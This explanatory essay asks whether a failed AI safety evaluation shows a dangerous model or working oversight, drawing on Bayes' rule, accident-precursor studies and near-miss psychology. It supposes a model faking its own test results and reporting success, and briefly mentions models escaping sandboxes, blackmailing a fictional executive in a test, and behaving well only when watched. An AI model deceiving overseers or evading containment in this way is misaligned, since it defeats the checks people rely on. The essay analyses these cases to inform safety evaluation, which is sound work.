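# Is a Failed AI Safety Evaluation Evidence of Danger or Evidence That Oversight Works?

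## Why can a failed safety evaluation be read in two ways?

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that develop large AI models usually run these tests before they release a model. Many publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that also describes its safeguards. When a model fails, some people take the failure as a sign that the model is dangerous, while others take it as a sign that the company's safety work is sound.

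In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model as an automated programmer. The testers give it a task it cannot finish honestly, and in 12 of 100 runs it fakes the results of its own checks and reports success. The company publishes the figure in the system card and adds that it has since retrained the model. From the same passage, one reader could reasonably conclude that the company has built a model that deceives the people it works for, and another that the company looked for deception, found it before any customer encountered it, and told the public.

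The word "failed" adds to the confusion because it can describe the model or the test. A failed evaluation is one in which the model behaved harmfully or crossed a risk threshold, a level the developer set in advance as calling for a response. In most of these cases, the test itself worked as designed. More rarely, the test setup failed to contain the harm.

### What evaluators test, and what can fail

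Some evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Testers often use a version of the model that rarely or never refuses, because they want to measure its ability rather than its willingness. Failing means that the model's ability is above the threshold. A model that fails has done what the testers asked, so the failure isn't misbehavior. The resulting danger depends on who will have access to the model and what safeguards prevent them from using the ability.

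Evaluations of harmful tendencies test what a model does when nobody has asked for harm. Testers build a scenario with a goal, some tools and a temptation, and record whether the model lies, sabotages the work or evades supervision. The faked checks in the invented case are an example. Finding a harmful tendency reflects more directly on the developer's training methods than finding an ability does, because the developer presumably wanted a model that would not act this way.

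Testers also red-team safeguards, which means they act as hostile users and try to get past the model's refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring around it. If they get through, the safeguard has failed. But the red team is part of the company's defences too, so the same result is evidence that another part of those defences is working.

Finally, the test environment can fail to contain the model. Evaluators usually run risky tests in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. If the model gets out and reaches a real network, or if a setup mistake gives it a real target instead of a simulated one, the test itself may harm people who never agreed to take part. A developer can hardly claim that testing caught the problem in time unless someone noticed the escape and stopped it.

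A single episode may fit several of these descriptions. A model that breaks out of a sandbox to look up the answer to a test question has shown an ability and a tendency, and has exposed a weakness in the containment. A reader who hears only that the model "failed a safety test" cannot tell which of these to worry about.

### A claim about the model and a claim about the institution

The danger reading is that a failure shows that the model, or the company's way of building models, is dangerous. The oversight reading is that a failure shows that the testing works, because the testers found the problem. Oversight here means the people, tests and monitoring meant to find dangerous behaviour, stop it and correct its cause.

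The danger reading is mainly about a model and the oversight reading is about an institution, so either can be true without the other. Both can also be true, although people who hold these views often argue as if one had to be wrong. Competent testers may be testing a dangerous model, and one result can raise the probability of both claims. A fairly harmless model may also fail a badly designed test, and that failure is poor evidence of either danger or good testing.

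The two readings require different evidence. Showing that the model is dangerous requires knowing whether it would act the same way outside the test, how often, and how much damage it could do. Showing that oversight works requires knowing what else the testers would have caught and what the company did with the finding. A sentence in a system card reporting that a model faked its checks in 12 of 100 runs provides little of either kind of evidence.

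The separation is incomplete because the company that tests a model is usually also the company that built it. A reader may admire the testers and still conclude that their employer makes dangerous models faster than it learns to make safe ones. This danger reading is about the company, and it gets stronger when good testers keep finding the same fault in one model after another.

### What "oversight works" can mean

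The phrase "oversight works" combines three claims: that oversight finds problems, stops them before they do harm, and corrects their cause. Experience in older industries shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots in the United States report dangerous incidents voluntarily and in confidence. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind a Boeing 757, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. As Tamuz recounted in *Understanding Accident Precursors* (2004), the data did not reach the right decision makers at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which took no corrective action until this kind of turbulence had led to several accidents. The reporting system found the problem but could only advise, and oversight as a whole did not correct the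 cause in time to prevent harm.

In another of Tamuz's examples, hospital pharmacists went a step further. When a prescription looked wrong, they called the resident physician who had written it and kept the error from reaching the patient. They recorded these calls carefully, but the pharmacy did not share the records with the residents or the people who trained them, so the sources of the errors may have gone undiscovered. There was no sign that the residents would write fewer bad prescriptions.

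Luck is also easy to mistake for successful prevention. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured nearly 200, after operators overfilled a column and petrol escaped from the top of a tower. The same tower had released vapour clouds at or near ground level six times in the previous ten years. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, writing in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), noted that BP investigated each release without questioning the basic design or system of operation behind it. Firefighters sometimes sprayed the cloud to make ignition less likely, but any of the six clouds could have exploded if it had met a source of ignition. An outsider who knew only that BP had recorded and investigated six releases without a death might have thought well of its oversight.

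Even finding a problem depends on how a problem is defined. Air traffic controllers did not report a near miss over La Guardia Airport in New York because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. Tamuz describes such events as "defined away". A developer that sets its thresholds narrowly can overlook a problem in the same way, without anyone being dishonest.

In the invented case of the faked checks, the published figure supports the claim that the testers find problems, at least of this sort. Whether oversight stopped the harm depends on facts the figure leaves out, such as whether the company's own engineers were already using the model for real work when the testers ran the scene. Whether oversight corrected the cause depends on whether the retraining removed the tendency to deceive or only taught the model to behave in scenes that resemble the test.

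### The same ambiguity in near misses

Accident researchers faced this puzzle long before AI developers did. They study near misses, which are events that could well have ended in disaster but did not. In November 1989, the crew of a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow came out of cloud seconds before touchdown and found that they had drifted beyond the airport's perimeter fence. They applied full power and, according to Risk & Regulation, cleared a hotel by little more than 12 feet.

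March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) give the classic statement of this ambiguity in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, a paper on how organisations learn from very rare events. They observe that when a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence of both the threat and its irrelevance. The near miss suggests that collisions are a real danger, but it also suggests that pilots and controllers can deal with the danger when it comes. An organisation can draw either lesson in good faith, and the event alone does not settle which one it should draw.

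A count of many events can still be read in two ways. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of surveillance at four airports equipped to track ground movements. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At John F. Kennedy International Airport, however, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 interactions, or about once in 18,600. That rate is very low, but on each of those eight occasions a few seconds' inattention might have caused a collision.

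Some organisations record an error that staff caught and corrected, such as a near collision, as a kind of failure because it revealed how close they came to disaster, while others record it as a success because it revealed their ability to avoid disaster. Writers on medical safety have worried that an organisation that records near misses as successes grows more confident in its present arrangements and looks less hard for what nearly went wrong. People seem to view near misses this way naturally. In the experiments that *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* describes, people rated managers who had narrowly escaped failure much like managers who had succeeded. *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, points out that many of computer security's success stories are also near misses, because somebody stopped the attack just in time.

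### How far a failed test resembles a near miss

A failed evaluation resembles a near miss. Usually nobody has been harmed, and the result matters because it may foretell something worse. Both may also be close to a line that somebody drew but still far from disaster. Air traffic controllers count a "loss of separation" when two aircraft come closer than the rules permit, typically 1,000 feet vertically and five nautical miles horizontally, although no collision is imminent at five miles. Hospitals draw the line much closer to harm. The World Health Organization defines a near miss as "an incident that did not reach the patient", which includes a bag of the wrong blood that staff have already connected to a patient's IV line. A developer's risk threshold is also such a line, and readers learn little from hearing that a model crossed it unless they know how far from harm the developer drew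 it.

The main difference between a safety test and a near miss is that testers stage the test to find failures. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, describes close calls as accidents that people avoided more by chance than by design. A staged test is safe by design, so when a model blackmails a fictional executive in a simulated office, no real executive is at risk.

A failed test is somewhat weaker evidence of danger than a near miss. A near miss shows that dangerous conditions arise in ordinary operation, while a failed test shows only that they arise when somebody sets out to create them, perhaps after hundreds of attempts. But a failed test is also weaker evidence that oversight works. When a 747 narrowly clears a hotel, the lack of casualties is at least weak evidence about the crew and their training, because people could have died. The lack of casualties in a simulated office is no evidence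 about the company's defences, because the simulation didn't test them. A failed test can show that the testers know how to look for dangerous behaviour, but not that a filter or monitor would have stopped the same act in the real world.

Containment failures are the exception. If a model leaves its sandbox and reaches a working network, real people are at risk, and whether they are harmed depends on defences and luck. This is a near miss in the full sense, or an accident if someone is harmed, even though it began as a test.

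The way airline investigators judge near misses also applies to staged tests. Macrae (2007), in *Analyzing Near-Miss Events*, studied 26 investigators at five airlines and two national safety agencies, and spent some 400 hours observing them at the largest airline. The investigators judged a near miss by which defences would have remained if the one that caught the error had failed, and gave little credit for the catch itself. Their standard example was the alarm that warns a crew to pull up before the aircraft hits the ground. If the alarm sounds and the crew climbs away, the system has worked as designed, but the investigators still called the situation "as bad as it gets" because nothing else stood between the aircraft and the ground. They were less concerned by a collision warning that the crew had expected and air traffic control was also tracking.

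By that standard, it matters a great deal when the testers in the invented case caught the faked checks. If they caught them early in development, with further tests, a trial release and monitoring still to come, the catch reflects fairly well on the company's oversight. If the same 12 runs turned up in the last test before release, after every earlier check had missed them, the company had only one safeguard left. Its system card could describe both cases in identical words.

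## Can one failure be evidence of danger and of working oversight at once?

Even if a system card doesn't show how late the testers caught the faked checks, a reader can estimate how probable the published result would be if the model were dangerous, or if the testers were careless. The reader can then use probability theory to update their beliefs based on those estimates. One failure can be good evidence both that a model is dangerous and that its developer's oversight works. It is less obvious whether the failure also raises the probability of the worst combination, a dangerous model under poor oversight.

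### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds on 90 of every 100 evenings with a kitchen fire and on 10 of every 100 evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the alarm is fairly strong evidence of fire.

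The probability of a fire also depends on how common fires are. If there is a fire on one evening in 100, the odds of fire before the alarm sounds are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, we multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of 9 to get 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. Someone who hears the alarm should go and look, even though the alarm is probably false.

Mathematicians usually write the rule with probabilities instead of odds:

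P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H), the prior, is the probability of a claim before the evidence is known. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall, and P(H | E) is the probability of the claim once the evidence is known.

### Two claims and four cases

Let D be the claim that a model is dangerous, and W the claim that the company's oversight works. W covers only finding dangerous behaviour and reporting it, not stopping the harm or correcting its cause. The observation is that the company's own testers found a failure and the company published it. (If an outsider had found it, the figures would be different and W might well fall.)

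Suppose a reader starts by giving D a probability of 20% and W a probability of 50%, and treats them as independent, so that learning about one would not change the probability of the other. The reader then estimates that, if the model is dangerous, a company with working oversight would report a failure 80% of the time, and a company with poor oversight only 20% of the time, because it would miss the problem or keep quiet. Safe models sometimes fail too, for instance when a test is badly designed, so the reader estimates that a company with a safe model would report a failure 10% of the time with working oversight and 5% with poor oversight. These numbers are all illustrative.

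The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary models.

| Case | Models | Reported failures | Share of all reported failures | Share of models with no reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, working oversight | 100 | 80 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Dangerous model, poor oversight | 100 | 20 | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Safe model, working oversight | 400 | 40 | 25% | 42.9% |
| Safe model, poor oversight | 400 | 20 | 12.5% | 45.2% |
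| All | 1,000 | 160 | 100% | 100% |

Companies report failures in 160 of the 1,000 models. Of those 160, 100 are dangerous, so a reported failure raises the probability of D from 20% to 62.5%. Working oversight accounts for 120 of the 160, so a reported failure also raises the probability of W from 50% to 75%. If the company reports no failure, the probability of D falls to about 12% and that of W to about 45%.

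A reported failure raises the probability both that the model is dangerous and that the company's oversight works, because both likelihood ratios are above 1. Half of the dangerous models lead to a reported failure, compared with 7.5% of the safe ones, a ratio of about 6.7 in favour of danger. Companies with working oversight report failures in 24% of their models, compared with 8% for companies with poor oversight, a ratio of 3 in favour of working oversight.

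In this example, a reported failure is stronger evidence of danger when the testers are good. Good testers are eight times as likely to report a failure in a dangerous model as in a safe one, and poor testers only four times. A reader who became certain that the oversight worked should therefore put the probability of danger at 80 in 120, or 67%, while a reader who became certain that it was poor should put it at 20 in 40, or 50%. A defender of the company might argue that nobody should worry about the model because the failure shows how good the testers are. Good testers may make harm less likely by catching what the model does, but their competence is no reason to think the model harmless.

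### When a failure makes the worst case more likely

The probability of the worst case, a dangerous model under poor oversight, rises from 10% to 12.5% after a reported failure and falls to about 9.5% without one. It rises after a failure even though poor oversight is then half as likely as before, because the share of companies with poor oversight that have a dangerous model increases by more, from one in five to one in two.

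Bayes' rule gives the general condition:

P(worst case | failure) = P(worst case) × P(failure | worst case) / P(failure)

In the worst case, a company has a dangerous model and poor oversight. Such a company reports a failure 20% of the time, while companies overall report one for 16% of models, so a reported failure multiplies the probability of the worst case by 1.25. It would lower that probability only if companies in the worst case reported failures less often than average.

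If such a company reported failures 10% of the time instead of 20%, the average would drop to 15%, and a reported failure would lower the probability of the worst case from 10% to about 6.7%. With the other figures unchanged, a reported failure would leave that probability at 10% if the company's reporting rate were just under 16%. Below that rate, the absence of a reported failure raises the probability of the worst case, to 10.6% if the company reports failures 10% of the time.

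People who disagree about whether a failure is reassuring may disagree about what a careless company would have done. That depends on how hard the failure was to find and what the company stood to lose by admitting it. If the model misbehaved within an hour of ordinary testing, and the law required every developer to disclose it, a careless company would have reported it almost as readily as a careful one. If testers needed months to find the problem and the company had strong commercial reasons to hide it, the report is much stronger evidence that oversight works, though it is still bad news about the model.

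### Why reassurance from a failure has a price

Of the 200 dangerous models in the example, 100 have a reported failure and 100 do not. Before learning whether a model has a reported failure, a reader has a 16% chance of raising their estimate that it is dangerous to 62.5% and an 84% chance of lowering it to about 12%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 20%, which is the reader's starting estimate. This holds for any claim and any observation, and is usually called conservation of expected evidence. When an unlikely observation would shift a belief a lot, its absence must shift the belief slightly the other way.

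If a failure makes someone more confident in a claim, a pass must therefore make them less confident in it. A pass here means only that the company reported no failure, so its value as evidence depends on how hard anyone looked. It also follows that no company can design a test that it should expect, on average, to raise confidence in its model. If it knows beforehand that it will be more confident whatever the result, it should either have that confidence already or stop expecting the test to provide it.

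*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a 2007 essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the mistake with a case from the Second World War. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans, whom the government would soon intern. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that a secret organisation was waiting to strike. A secret organisation might wait, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no such organisation, so it was evidence against one. If the lack of sabotage had been evidence for such an organisation, an act of sabotage would have been evidence against it, which nobody at the time would have accepted.

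Some readers of the essay replied that Warren may have had more than two possibilities in mind, which is partly right. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no conspiracy, a 30% chance of an impatient one that had only a 20% chance of waiting this long, and a 10% chance of a patient one that would certainly have waited. The lack of action raises the probability of a patient conspiracy from 10% to about 13%, but lowers the probability of any conspiracy from 40% to 21%. Warren could have said that any conspirators were probably patient, but he should not have become more confident that they existed.

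If an AI model suspected of behaving well only while it is watched passes a safety evaluation, hidden danger becomes more likely relative to open danger, and may become slightly more likely in absolute terms. The pass should still lower the overall probability that the model is dangerous, unless a dangerous model would pass as often as a safe one.

Companies can make the same mistake as Warren. If a company presents a failure as proof of rigorous testing, it must accept that a system card without failures is at least weak evidence of less rigorous testing. It breaks the rule if it also calls the clean card proof of rigorous testing. It can still cite the clean card as evidence that the model is safe, because that is a different claim and D falls after a pass in the example. But it must then count the earlier failure as evidence of danger.

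A critic can consistently hold that a failure is evidence of a dangerous model and that a clean card is evidence of poor testing, since the example supports both. But if the critic concludes that a company's models are dangerous whether they pass or fail, the results don't support that conclusion, because no result could have counted in the company's favour.

One can consistently hold that a failure is alarming while a pass is almost no evidence of safety, provided that failures are rare even among dangerous models. Suppose that 5% of dangerous models and 0.1% of safe ones have a reported failure. If the initial probability of danger is 20%, a failure raises it to about 93%, and a pass lowers it only to about 19%. Yudkowsky makes the same point about fossils in his essay. They form so rarely that a gap in the record is very weak evidence that a species never existed. But anyone who takes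 this position about AI tests must believe that the tests miss nearly all dangerous models, which is a severe judgement on the oversight. The position is also hard to maintain if most system cards report failures of the same kind.

A reader can also consistently be unmoved by either result. If developers always publish some failure, whatever the model is like, then the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a failure alone is uninformative. The reader can still learn from the details, such as how often the model misbehaved and how much prompting it needed. It is sensible to decide before the results come out which details would count for or against a claim.

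### Are accident precursors good news or bad news?

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries faced this problem when they began to study accident precursors, the conditions and events that lead up to accidents. Smith and Borgonovo (2007) noted in *Decision Making During Nuclear Power Plant Incidents* that precursor analysis had been part of US nuclear regulation for more than 25 years.

The nuclear method estimates how close an event came to damaging the reactor core. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) explains that the analyst calculates the probability of core damage given what went wrong, then subtracts the baseline probability for the same period. The baseline is 1 − e^(−fT), where f is the normal frequency of core damage and T is the length of the period. If the baseline is 1 in 100,000 and a failed pump raises the probability to 1 in 1,000, the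 event's score is 99 in 100,000.

The score measures the danger on that occasion, and engineers can use it to decide which events to investigate. Even a high score does not by itself show that the plant is riskier than they had believed. If they expected pumps to fail about this often, they have learned little about the plant.

Around 1990 several risk analysts studied the value of near misses as evidence, among them Stan Kaplan, who used the space shuttle as his example, and Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh. Kaplan and Garrick had already applied Bayes' rule to an uneventful record in *On the Use of a Bayesian Reasoning in Safety and Reliability Decisions* (1979), showing that the history of rail shipments of spent nuclear fuel made a high rate of radioactive release very unlikely.

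A near miss is harder to interpret than an uneventful record because the accident rate depends on both how often precursors arise and what share of them become accidents. A precursor that ends harmlessly is evidence that precursors are more common than the analyst thought and that a smaller share of them become accidents. Which effect is larger depends on what the analyst was unsure about.

Suppose engineers know that a pump fails about once in ten years. They think its backup is equally likely to be a good one, which lets 10% of pump failures become accidents, or a bad one, which lets through 90%. They therefore estimate the accident rate at 5% a year. If the pump then fails and the backup holds, the backup is 90% likely to be the good one, and the near miss lowers their estimate to 1.8% a year. Now suppose instead that they know the backup works half the time, but think the pump is equally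 likely to fail in 1% of years or in 19%. Their estimate again starts at 5% a year. If the pump fails and the backup holds, the pump is 95% likely to be the unreliable kind, and the estimate rises to about 9% a year.

A run of good outcomes may provide little reassurance, as with the six harmless vapour releases at BP's Texas City refinery. If each release had had a 50% chance of exploding, the probability of six harmless ones in a row would have been 1 in 64. At a 5% chance each, it would have been about 3 in 4. The record was therefore strong evidence against a 50% chance, but very weak evidence for 5% over 10%, since six harmless releases are only 1.4 times as probable at 5%. At six releases a decade, a 5% chance means an explosion about every 33 years, and a 10% chance means one about every 17 years.

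Choosing what to count as a precursor can also make bad news look good. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a study of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat during re-entry. Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck used data from the first 33 flights, and technicians told her that maintenance had turned up a few very poorly bonded tiles. In 1990 they put the risk of losing the shuttle because of its tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA apparently thought this was too high, since several flights had passed without losing a tile, and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded ones. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then the shuttle lost two more tiles, and the estimate went back to about 1 in 1,000.

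Paté-Cornell concludes that the contractor chose the wrong precursor, because lost tiles were too rare to support a statistic, while the weak bonds had revealed the problem before any tile came off. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 does not quite prove her figure, since the debris seems to have first struck a part of the left wing that her study had mostly left out, but her argument about what to count is persuasive without it. A failed safety evaluation is more like a weak bond than a lost tile. A company that responds to a failed test by saying that no customer has been harmed repeats the contractor's choice, and for a new model the record of customer use is even shorter than 68 flights.

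A four-case table cannot capture everything that makes some precursors bad news. Maggio, Groen and colleagues point out in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* that risk models often rest on historical or generic failure statistics, while anomalies give information about the failure mechanisms actually at work in the system. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) likewise observes that a precursor may reveal a kind of failure that nobody knew about. A reader who had never imagined a particular danger could not have included it in the original 20% prior. When a model surprises its own developers, that is a reason to think their list of dangers was too short and the prior was too low.

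### Do invented numbers prove anything?

The inputs to the four-case table are invented, and someone who can choose the inputs to a calculation can usually get the answer they want. No one knows how often careless AI developers report failures in dangerous models, so there is good reason to distrust a figure like 12.5%. But the claim that one failure can support both D and W does not depend on exact figures. The failure makes D more likely if dangerous models lead to reported failures more often than safe ones do, and it makes W more likely if working oversight leads to reported failures more often than poor oversight does.

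Risk analysts have long had to work without good statistics, because the accidents they study are rare. Paté-Cornell defends Bayesian reasoning, arguing that it can produce probabilities from a prior and the signal's error rates, without a large database. Kaplan and Garrick predicted how new turbine blades would perform by combining limited data on them with experience of earlier blades, and a forecaster could treat a new AI model similarly. The results still depend on the method. Analysts had proposed various ways of estimating accident rates from near misses, and it was unclear which to use, so Bier and Yi (1995) used simulations to compare several of them in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*.

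Comparing reported failures without estimating how many went unreported still involves a guess about reporting rates. Paté-Cornell's group estimated the dangers of anaesthesia from anonymous reports by Australian anaesthetists, which included 29 cases of a breathing tube placed in the oesophagus and 27 of a severe allergic reaction. The group assumed that anaesthetists reported 10% of the misplaced tubes and 20% of the allergic reactions, and so estimated 2.6 misplaced tubes and 1.2 reactions per 10,000 operations. Someone who distrusted those rates and compared the 29 with the 27 would have been assuming that the rates were equal, which is also a guess and probably a worse one.

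The assumption that D and W are independent is more doubtful than any single number, because a company that cuts corners in testing may also cut them in training. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) argues that a Bayesian analysis of precursors needs priors that reflect how the parts of a system depend on one another. The National Academy of Engineering warns that risk models sometimes wrongly treat two events as independent. It suggests checking the models against precursors, since linked failures will occur together more often than the model predicts.

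Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which conclusions are sturdy.

| Assumption changed | D after a failure | W after a failure | Worst case, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 75% | 10% → 12.5% |
| In the worst case, companies report failures 10% of the time, not 20% | 60% | 80% | 10% → 6.7% |
| Three-quarters of dangerous models are under poor oversight | 53% | 64% | 15% → 23% |
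| The reader starts with D at 5% | 26% | 70% | 2.5% → 5.2% |
| The reader starts with D at 50% | 87% | 78% | 25% → 17% |

D and W rise in every row, but the probability of the worst case, a dangerous model under poor oversight, rises in some rows and falls in others. If most dangerous models are under poor oversight, a failure makes the worst case about 50% more likely. In the last two rows, the two readers agree about how often each kind of company reports failures and differ only in how dangerous they thought the model was beforehand. After the failure, the trusting reader should consider the worst case twice as likely as before, and the suspicious reader should consider it almost a third less likely. With these reporting rates, a failure makes the worst case more likely if the reader's prior probability of danger is below about 29%, and less likely if it is above that. Two people can therefore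 reason correctly from the same system card and change their estimates of the worst case in opposite directions.

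## Why do people find near misses reassuring?

Careful readers of the same system card can change their estimates in opposite directions, but most people who hear of a narrow escape seem to relax. Psychologists have found this among students, NASA staff, pilots and the general public. In some of the experiments, people felt safer without any reason to think the odds had improved, so relief after a narrow escape is a poor guide to what it showed.

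### Experiments on narrow escapes

In the first experiment of *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Both students and a group of NASA employees and contractors tended to rate the manager who had a near miss much like the one who succeeded, but rated the one who failed significantly differently. Dillon and Tinsley think that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near miss, both the manager and the organisation lose a chance to learn.

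*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* also describes an experiment on what people choose to do. Participants planned a vehicle's operations day by day and could look up estimates of damage to its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

The researchers Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey found something similar among pilots. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports that they asked 142 pilots to read stories about fictional colleagues who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. Each story began the same way for every reader, but the ending varied. In different versions, the fictional pilot landed without incident, flew into cloud and managed to turn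 back, or flew into cloud and crashed. The participants judged the pilots who crashed to have made worse decisions and taken more risk, but judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights.

All the fictional pilots took the same risk when they took off, so how their flights ended should have made little difference to how risky that decision looked. A pilot who turns back safely may deserve some credit for flying skill, but that does not make the decision to take off any wiser. Walmsley warned against applying the result to all of aviation, because his participants mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

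Memory may make the problem worse, because someone who remembers expecting a safe landing has little reason to ask why it happened. Walmsley and Gilbey asked another 62 pilots to predict how three planned flights would end. Ten days later, they told the pilots the outcomes and asked them to recall their predictions. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember thinking that outcome was more likely than they had at the time.

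*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who had information about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a further experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

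Most of these results come from imagined situations, and people may behave differently in a real storm. *Close encounters* cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter expected that some of them might ignore the next warning, but found that the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about Hurricane Fran. People may also learn a different lesson from taking precautions against a false alarm than from sitting out a storm unharmed.

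### Feeling safer at the same odds

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people were lowering their sense of the risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of damage. They had also considered whether the participants had learned something from the near miss. If a house is still standing after a storm, perhaps it is safer than its owner thought, and the owner should lower the estimated probability of damage.

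Dillon and Tinsley distinguish perceived risk, which is how dangerous a situation feels, from statistical risk, which is the calculated probability of failure. Suppose a forecaster tells two neighbours there is a 10% chance a hurricane will damage their homes. Both believe the figure, but one stayed at home through an earlier storm that turned away at the last moment. That neighbour can repeat the figure correctly and still feel it is nothing to worry about. They speculate that the number comes from following rules, while the feeling comes from association, because the word "hurricane" brings back the memory of a night when nothing happened.

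The evacuation experiment supports this account because participants were given a probability. Having escaped by luck before gave them little reason to revise it, but still affected their decisions. The experiment doesn't completely rule out that they reasoned their way to those decisions, since they might have distrusted the figure or thought their imagined house was better protected than most.

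Dillon later suggested that near misses mainly change how people perceive the danger or the consequences, rather than how likely they think the event is. That could also be rational, because the expected loss from a storm is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Someone who has been through a direct hit and lost only a few roof tiles has learned something about the damage, but a storm that turned away provides no information about what a direct hit would do.

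If people can accept a probability and still feel safer than it warrants, publishing accurate figures will not fully correct the mistake. Dillon concludes that the account given with the facts can affect how people react to them. Engineers at an AI company could agree that a model fakes its checks in 12% of runs, remember three earlier models with similar figures and no disaster, and feel no urgency about the fourth.

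### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

A hillside house survives a mudslide because some trees happen to stand in the way. Its owner could truthfully say that the house came through unharmed, or that the mud would have buried it if the trees had grown a few metres to the left. Dillon calls the same event a resilient near miss when people see it as a disaster they avoided, and a vulnerable near miss when they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

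Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested the effect of these interpretations in a 2012 paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). They asked about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants varied in how much real expertise they had with the hazards. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions, while those who interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

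In Dillon's summary, people given the vulnerable version of a near miss, which stresses the danger, are more likely to protect themselves than people given the resilient version. This does not show that they are more careful than people who have heard of no near miss. Stressing the danger may only cancel the false reassurance, though that would still be useful to anyone trying to learn from the event.

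People also differ in which interpretation comes naturally to them. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* tested 21 questionnaire items about near misses on 298 people recruited online and kept the 10 that worked best. The score from those 10 items predicted how individuals responded to a disaster scenario. Some of the disagreement about a failed AI test may therefore come from readers' temperaments, and would remain even if they all had the same information.

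Wording could have the same effect in the invented case of the faked checks. "Our tests caught the model faking results before release" describes a resilient near miss, while "the model passed every check until the last test before release" describes a vulnerable one. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the company chooses which one to publish.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. On earlier flights, gas had eroded some of the rings and sometimes blown past them, which engineers called blow-by, but none of those flights had ended in disaster.

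Before Challenger's last flight, officials considered the erosion of a seal ring on an earlier mission, 51-C, which had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials said that the seal had "a safety factor of three".

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman explained what was wrong with this reasoning. A bridge with a safety factor of three is designed to carry three times the expected load without permanently bending, cracking or breaking. The extra strength allows for unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode at all,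 so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as intended, and no one could infer a margin of safety from it.

Feynman argued that the deepest erosion so far was no upper limit on the damage the next flight might suffer, because nobody understood what caused the erosion and it varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint. It had already reached one third of the radius, and the same conditions might produce three times as much. If he was right, officials could not defend the flawed design by saying that its damage had a known limit.

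NASA did have a mathematical model of the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data rather than from understanding the physics. It assumed that erosion increased with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring:

erosion ∝ heat^0.58

According to this formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by only about 50%, and tripling the erosion would take more than six times the heat. Erosion of a third of the radius would therefore look comfortably far from failure. However, the data points were widely scattered, some at twice the value on the curve and some at half. Feynman concluded that erosion twice as deep as predicted was reasonable to expect from this uncertainty alone. If the model predicted erosion of one third of the radius, the real figure could easily be two thirds, even before allowing for uncertainty in the formula's other constants or in the strength of the gas jet.

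The depth of erosion was also an incomplete measure of the danger. Blow-by showed that a ring might fail to seal even if the gas had eroded it only partly or not at all. A test of how deep a cut a ring could survive did not address this.

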